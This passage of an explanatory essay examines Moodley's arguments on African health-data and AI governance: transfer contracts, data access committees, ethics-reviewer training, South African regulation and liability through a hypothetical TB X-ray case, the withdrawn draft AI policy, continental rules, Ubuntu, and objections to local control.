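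Of the findings in the four studies, these preferences most directly support Moodley's position on local rules. However, they come from one person per country, and the researchers do not report how many people held each one. The researchers say they reached "saturation", the point at which new interviews stop producing new ideas, for the continent as a whole but not for any single country.

The law has also changed since then. Kabanda and colleagues counted about 18 sub-Saharan countries with a comprehensive data protection law in force. *The Ubuntu Way*, a later article on AI in health research, reports at least 36 among the 54 countries of the whole continent. The two counts cover different regions, but some people who told the researchers that their country had no law would probably answer differently now.

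Interviewees also wanted things a statute can't easily supply, such as two or three years to publish before others could use their data, and benefits for the communities that had provided it. One described splitting a prize for a scientific paper equally between the San Council, which represents one of the peoples involved in the research, and the doctoral student who did the work. Brown and colleagues conclude that trust and research integrity matter more than the security that laws provide. That is hard to reconcile with the interviewees' demand for binding law, unless law is the minimum strangers need to begin cooperating. People who have been cheated before have good reason to want enforceable rules, even if researchers who already trust each other may manage without many.

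### Standard contracts, access committees and money

Kabanda and colleagues recommend standard templates for DTAs because the contracts vary between projects and countries and take time to negotiate. A template could settle in advance whether the recipient may pass the data on and who gets credit. The committee survey shows the need, since only 36% of members said their institution had a separate DTA, and 24% said it had one combined with an MTA. A template would help small institutions without lawyers the most. It would not stop a partner abroad from ignoring the contract, as the Sanger dispute shows.

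Of the ethics committee members surveyed, 74% said their committees review transfer agreements, which some scholars consider a job for lawyers. A data access committee (DAC) could take over part of the work by handling later requests for the data. One scientist described a DAC that rejected weak proposals and gave the original team an embargo of two to three years. Committee members liked the idea of DACs but expected trouble finding enough people with the right mix of skills. In a small country, the same few experts might end up on every committee. One member suggested setting up DACs as subcommittees of existing research ethics committees, which would be cheaper but would add work for committees already short of staff.

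Both remedies cost money after a grant has ended, when scientists are most likely to ask for old data. Just over half of the scientists surveyed (51.8%) said their organisation did not fund data management after a project ended. If a new law required secure storage and careful review but provided no funding for them, institutions could refuse requests, or more sharing could move to private email.

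### Moodley's part in training ethics reviewers

Moodley has worked on the shortage of trained reviewers for longer than she has written about AI. *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa* (Essack, Ndebele and colleagues, 2025), a review she co-wrote, describes Advancing Research Ethics Training in Southern Africa (ARESA), a diploma programme that Stellenbosch ran with the University of North Carolina on an NIH grant from 2011 to 2016. Students took three intensive two-week modules over a year, watched ethics committees at work and completed a practical assignment.

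ARESA's 40 graduates wrote or co-wrote 16 journal articles based on their work there, and two have since finished doctorates in a follow-on programme. Nobody appears to have measured whether committees with ARESA graduates make better decisions. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained reviewers the same AI protocol with known flaws and counting how many each group caught. ARESA's modules covered ethics, law and human rights, review by both the host and the sponsor country, and vulnerable participants. None was devoted to data science, so reviewers who trained there would still need more training to judge an algorithm.

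Essack and colleagues report that some ARESA students arrived with weak critical thinking skills, which were hard to improve in a year, and they suggest a two-year course. Local capacity can also be vulnerable when it depends on foreign money. In a related programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Kinshasa School of Public Health closed its master's concentration in bioethics because it could not afford to continue after NIH funding ended, and moved parts of the teaching into other courses.

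### Community engagement when nobody meets the participants

Training reviewers does not give the public a say, and the usual ways of consulting participants work badly for big data. Researchers can invite clinical trial participants to a meeting, but a study using phone records may involve millions of people, who cannot opt out without giving up their phones.

Day and Rennie (2023), in *Data science research in sub-Saharan Africa*, explain REDSSA's answer, crowdsourcing, in which organisers invite anyone to suggest solutions to a problem and then publish the best ideas for others to use. Day and Rennie doubt that people who have never heard of data science could redesign the way governments collect health data, and such designs would need changes in regulation anyway. They would rather ask members of the public how researchers should explain data science and discuss it with them. That question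 is more realistic, but it gives the public influence only over how researchers talk to them, not over the data. Even then, low turnout could leave a few well-connected people speaking for everyone.

In *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa*, Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to involve communities before deciding what to build, and to work in local languages. They argue that AI can harm whole groups, which individual consent does not address. For example, a chatbot that replaces conversations with health workers could clash with the value many communities place on caring for one another in person. But when developers combine old clinic records, social media posts and government databases, the community is hard to identify. Researchers also have to reach people offline, since only 43% of Africans had internet access in 2021.

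## What the rules for health AI cover and what Moodley wants added

Once a hospital buys a finished AI program, bodies other than research ethics committees have to decide whether it is safe, how doctors may use it and who pays if it harms someone. Moodley addressed these questions in an article in the *South African Medical Journal* in early 2024, which she wrote alone with funding from REDSSA. She argued that South Africa's rules had not caught up with AI, and several of them have changed since.

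### Moodley's argument in 2024

Moodley points out that AI depends on big data, and that medical data reflect the system that produced them. Researchers long excluded women and children from clinical trials, and people with disabilities and some ethnic groups are still poorly represented. A program trained on these data may give worse advice about groups with few examples in them, and a busy doctor may trust that advice anyway.

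Moodley also writes that people supply data for free, while companies profit by selling the services they build from it. Rich countries have better access to generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), and she warns that they may be able to extract data from poorer countries faster than before, much as happened with biological samples. She therefore argues that poorer countries should adapt global guidance "or, better still, develop their own guidelines".

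Moodley's concerns about bias and extraction are in tension, because the usual remedy for unrepresentative data is to share more African data, while the remedy for extraction is to control its release. Benefit sharing might reconcile the two, but she gives it one sentence. Her claim about extraction also has less support than her claim about bias, since she offers it as a possibility, by analogy with samples, and names no case of an AI company taking African health data.

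Moodley warns that moving too fast creates "ethical debt", a term she takes from a 2021 article by Petrozzino. Ethical debt builds up when developers release a tool without working out whom it might hurt. It is similar to technical debt, which programmers build up when they release software without adequate checks and leave the repairs for later. In medicine, the harm is likely to fall on patients rather than on the developers.

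For the content of the rules, she applies six principles that the WHO published in 2021:

1. **Autonomy.** Patients should know about and agree to both the use of their data and the use of AI in their care, which is difficult where few people understand data science.
2. **Well-being and safety.** Developers need accurate, unbiased data, and sick children need particular protection.
3. **Transparency.** Doctors should be able to find out why a program gave its answer, either because it is simple enough to inspect or because a second program explains it.
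4. **Accountability.** AI developers, many of whom work outside medicine, should meet standards as high as those for makers of drugs and devices.
5. **Equity.** Poorer places should get access to the technology and a share of the benefits.
6. **Sustainability.** The energy and water that data centres use count as costs.

None of these principles specifies who should compensate an injured patient, so Moodley also calls for legislation on liability, or legal responsibility for harm. A doctor might reject good advice from a program or follow bad advice. She wants the law to treat negligence involving machines like human negligence, but does not say whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor should pay, or whether the patient should have to prove fault.

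### An imported X-ray program, from training to a missed case

South African mobile clinics use AI to look for signs of tuberculosis (TB) in chest X-rays. By December 2024, one programme had reached more than 450,000 people through 33 clinics, according to Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). Suppose a province buys this kind of AI software from a European company.

The company trained it mostly on X-rays from Europe and Asia. South African law did not cover those images in early 2024 and still does not, because POPIA applies to organisations that process personal information in South Africa. If a Cape Town hospital supplied some of the images, POPIA did apply and still does. Section 72 of POPIA allows transfers abroad on a few grounds. The most practical is a contract that binds the recipient to similar protection.

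The hospital might, however, replace each patient's name with a code and keep the key. Gooden and Thaldar (2024), in *The proposed Code of Conduct for Research in South Africa*, explain that the law is unsettled on whether POPIA then covers the company's copy. The Act applies if the test is whether anyone in the world could identify the patients, since the hospital could, but not if the test is whether the company could. Gooden and Thaldar prefer the second test, under which the company could train a program on coded South African X-rays without the Act applying.

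Images collected for research also fall under national ethics guidelines. In early 2024 the 2015 guidelines still applied, and Moodley noted that the draft replacement had nothing on AI, although the NHREC was preparing a section. The NHREC's 2024 guidelines give committees 11 questions to ask about an AI study, including whether the system suits South African conditions and how researchers will handle participants' data after death. Committees must consider benefit sharing, and the guidelines advise them to consult data scientists. This meets one of Moodley's complaints, though she did not claim to have written the AI section.

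Before clinics can use the program, its maker has to deal with the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Software intended for diagnosis already counted as a medical device in early 2024. But as Donnelly (2022) explains in *First Do No Harm*, SAHPRA reviewed devices once, against fixed specifications. A single review suits a thermometer, but not a program that changes as it learns from new data.

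SAHPRA issued guidance on AI devices in September 2025. Manufacturers now need evidence of safety, effectiveness and efforts to reduce bias, and SAHPRA expects them to monitor performance after sale and report harm. SAHPRA deferred detailed rules for programs that change after approval, so it has only partly closed the gap Donnelly identified.

A program that does well in tests abroad can still fail locally. If 20 of every 1,000 people screened have TB, a program that detects 90% of cases misses two. If it detects only 70% at a rural clinic where the disease tends to look different on an X-ray, it misses six. Testing the program on X-rays from that clinic would reveal the problem. Staff could then lower the score at which they send someone for a laboratory test, though they would also test more healthy people. In 2026, the AI task team of the South African Medical Association (SAMA), which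 represents doctors, argued that this kind of local testing should be compulsory.

When the program is in use, section 71 of POPIA generally forbids the clinic from basing decisions that substantially affect a person on automated processing alone. If the program alone decides who goes home without further tests, the clinic may be breaking the law. Section 71 was in force in early 2024, and it is a stronger protection than Moodley's article suggests. She notes that laws increasingly recognise a right not to be subject to such decisions, but she doesn't mention that POPIA is one of them.

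Doctors also answer to the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), whose guidelines in early 2024 had nothing specific on AI. In December 2025, the council announced Booklet 20 in its *Updated Ethical Guidelines*. Under the booklet, AI may support a practitioner's judgement but never replace it, and the practitioner remains fully accountable.

SAMA's task team welcomed Booklet 20 but found it hard to apply. It does not define meaningful human oversight, so a nurse who approves every result without looking at the X-ray might satisfy a careless reading of the rules and still breach section 71. The team asked for a standard consent form and three levels of risk, with safeguards that get stricter as the risk rises. The proposed levels need work because they overlap. A tool whose advice a clinician reviews is "moderate" risk and a system that informs diagnosis is "high" risk, but the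 X-ray program is both. SAMA has an interest in the rules because its members carry the responsibility that the booklet assigns.

Suppose the program gives a woman with TB a low score, a clinician agrees, and she becomes seriously ill months later. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the clinician failed to act as a reasonable practitioner would have. Townsend and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa*, think a doctor could hardly be expected to foresee errors that even the developers may be unable to see.

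She may have a better claim under the Consumer Protection Act of 2008, which imposes strict liability for defective goods, including software, so she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Townsend and colleagues read "supplier" as covering both the developer and the clinic, so she might not have to sue a company in Europe. Moodley thought the Act might help "to a certain extent", which seems too cautious for this case. But the woman would still have to show that the program was defective. If the company had disclosed that the program misses one case in ten, a court might decide that it had worked as intended.

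Of the four stages, compensation has changed least since Moodley called for new legislation. Booklet 20 clarifies whom the council can discipline but does not create a fund for patients. Donnelly proposes statutory strict liability and compulsory insurance, which is more specific than Moodley's proposal and would protect a patient even if nobody could tell who made the mistake.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

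SAHPRA and the HPCSA have acted without a finished national policy on AI. The government published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). News24 had found the false references, which ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes to AI. Moodley had warned in 2024 that invented information from language models could contaminate medical evidence.

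The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version is due before cabinet by March 2027 and that the public will be able to comment only after that. In the 1 December opinion piece *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules in*, Whitehead (2026) still treated the rewrite as an opportunity ahead. Even after the policy is finished, giving patients new rights will require legislation.

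### Rules elsewhere in Africa

Townsend and colleagues examined 118 laws, policies and guidelines from 12 English-speaking African countries and found no law written specifically for AI. They chose countries that had hosted H3Africa genomics projects, so the sample probably favours places with active research. Existing law still covered a good deal, since nine of the countries had dedicated data protection laws and 11 had strict liability for defective products. In Rwanda, the agency that approved an unsafe product can itself be liable, which gives it a strong reason to be careful and perhaps to approve very little.

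Only South Africa, Kenya and Uganda included software in their definition of a medical device. Malawi's consumer law covers only tangible goods, so it excludes software. In seven countries, someone who buys goods to produce other goods or services for sale does not count as a consumer, so a private hospital that buys a faulty AI program may have little protection. A short amendment to each law could close these gaps, which a general AI act might leave in place.

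The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, wants a framework for the continent. *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*, by Africa CDC staff and co-authors (Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues, 2025), sets out nine steps, from identifying a health need to recording what happened after deployment. It calls for developers to test programs on data from the places that will use them, and lists liability among the legal challenges. The plan is mostly about managing a project well. One step is for countries to "establish regulatory mechanisms", but the paper does not specify which body should have the power to refuse a product.

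The Science for Africa Foundation, a Nairobi-based research charity, gathered views from more than 300 people in 43 countries for its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Global Health in Africa*. It found no AI strategy or policy specific to health, although Mauritius had included health priorities in its national AI strategy. Ministries of communications usually run AI policy and may not understand what hospitals need. More than half of the southern African respondents, who were mostly researchers and policymakers, did not know their own country's policies or laws on AI. The survey dates from 2023, so some of them may know more now.

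The foundation also found that African governments rely heavily on experts from richer countries to write policy. That complicates Moodley's call for countries to develop their own guidelines, because a parliament can pass a law that foreign consultants drafted.

### What is African about the values

Moodley and her co-authors appeal to dignity, solidarity, reciprocity and social justice. People in Europe and Latin America defend these values too, and Moodley's 2024 article relies on the WHO's principles and an American "AI Bill of Rights". In a 2023 editorial, she and Rennie also saw no need to reinvent the general principles. Her case for African rules therefore has to rest mainly on local conditions and on who makes the decisions.

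Other writers look for a more distinctive foundation in Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become full persons through their relationships with others. In *Data-Driven HIV Humanitarianism, Data Colonialism, and Data Ethics*, Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths (2026) apply it to HIV programmes. Foreign funders pay for about 40% of HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries, so their decisions about patient data affect millions of people. A patient who depends on a programme for medicine may not feel free to refuse its data collection. Mwinsa and colleagues want to make data collection fairer rather than reduce it, through transparent agreements, enforceable benefit sharing and accountability to communities.

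Ubuntu makes the most practical difference when a whole group can be harmed. In Zimbabwe, health workers use AI to screen mining communities for silicosis, a lung disease that miners get from dust. Suppose every miner in a village agrees to let his X-ray be used, and a company stops hiring there after learning from the results that the village has a high rate of disease. Each miner consented, but the decision harms the whole village, including people who were never screened. Because Ubuntu starts from the community, it gives a clear reason to consult the village as well as each miner.

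Elsewhere the difference is smaller. SAMA's task team uses Ubuntu to argue for plain language, rural access and tools that work in public hospitals, but the WHO's principle of equity would also support these. Ubuntu could weaken individual control, since someone might argue that good members of a community owe it their data. Ubuntu is also a southern African ethic with no obvious authority in Egypt or Senegal, so it is a better basis for South Africa's rules than for the continent's.

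### Objections to local rules

Strict rules could keep African data out of research that would help Africans. Fewer than 2% of analysed human genomes come from Africans, and tests developed on other populations can work poorly for them. In *Toward an open access genomics database of South Africans*, Thaldar, Gooden and Donnelly (2023) propose a database that anyone in the world could use. They base it on a Harvard project whose volunteers must get full marks on a test about the risks before they can publish their genomes. Users of the South African version would also be asked to register. Thaldar and colleagues argue that adults who understand the danger to their privacy should be free to accept it.

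POPIA already makes this harder. Because genomes are sensitive and users could be in any country, the database would need prior authorisation from the Information Regulator, which enforces the Act, unless a code of conduct for research was in force. The Academy of Science of South Africa submitted a code in April 2023, but it was still awaiting approval in February 2024.

Tiered consent is the best reply in Moodley's work, since a form could offer volunteers public release as one option. But tiered consent cannot preserve her other safeguards once a genome is public. A company can then use the genome to develop a product without sharing the proceeds, and a volunteer who withdraws cannot recall the copies. Moodley and Thaldar's team disagree about whether a person's informed choice is enough. Her position is stronger where the data also reveal something about relatives who made no such choice.

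Thaldar does not oppose local control. In *Data governance in African health research* (2024), he notes criticism that "genomic sovereignty", under which a nation or group owns its people's genomic data, limits international collaboration. But he also highlights work urging South Africa to recognise that local research institutions own the data they generate. He and Moodley could probably agree on stronger contracts for South African universities while disagreeing about a volunteer's right to give data away.

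National rules may also split the market. If every country requires its own approval, the maker of the X-ray program may seek it in South Africa and ignore Malawi. Moodley calls it imperative to harmonise regulation, but does not say which parts should be common. Countries could, for example, accept the same technical file but each require a test on local patients. Continental agreement is slow, however. The African Union adopted its convention on cyber security and data protection in 2014, but the convention did not get the 15 ratifications needed to enter into force until May 2023.

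Weak enforcement is the hardest objection for Moodley to answer. The Science for Africa Foundation cites research finding that most African countries enforce data protection poorly and have courts with little experience of it. There are exceptions. In 2025 a court in Abuja, Nigeria, ordered Domino's Pizza to pay a customer three million naira for marketing messages sent after another company had passed on his details. But he knew about the messages because they arrived on his phone, whereas a patient whose X-ray helped to train a program abroad would probably never find out.

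Moodley has responded to weak enforcement by training ethics reviewers and pressing for a working national ethics council. That helps with research but does little for products that hospitals buy, whose oversight depends on SAHPRA, the Information Regulator and the courts. SAMA's task team proposes a more direct measure, which is to require AI companies selling to South African health services to agree to settle disputes in South Africa. A province could put that condition in its next purchase contract without waiting for a new law. It could also withhold payment, an advantage Stellenbosch lacked in the Sanger dispute.
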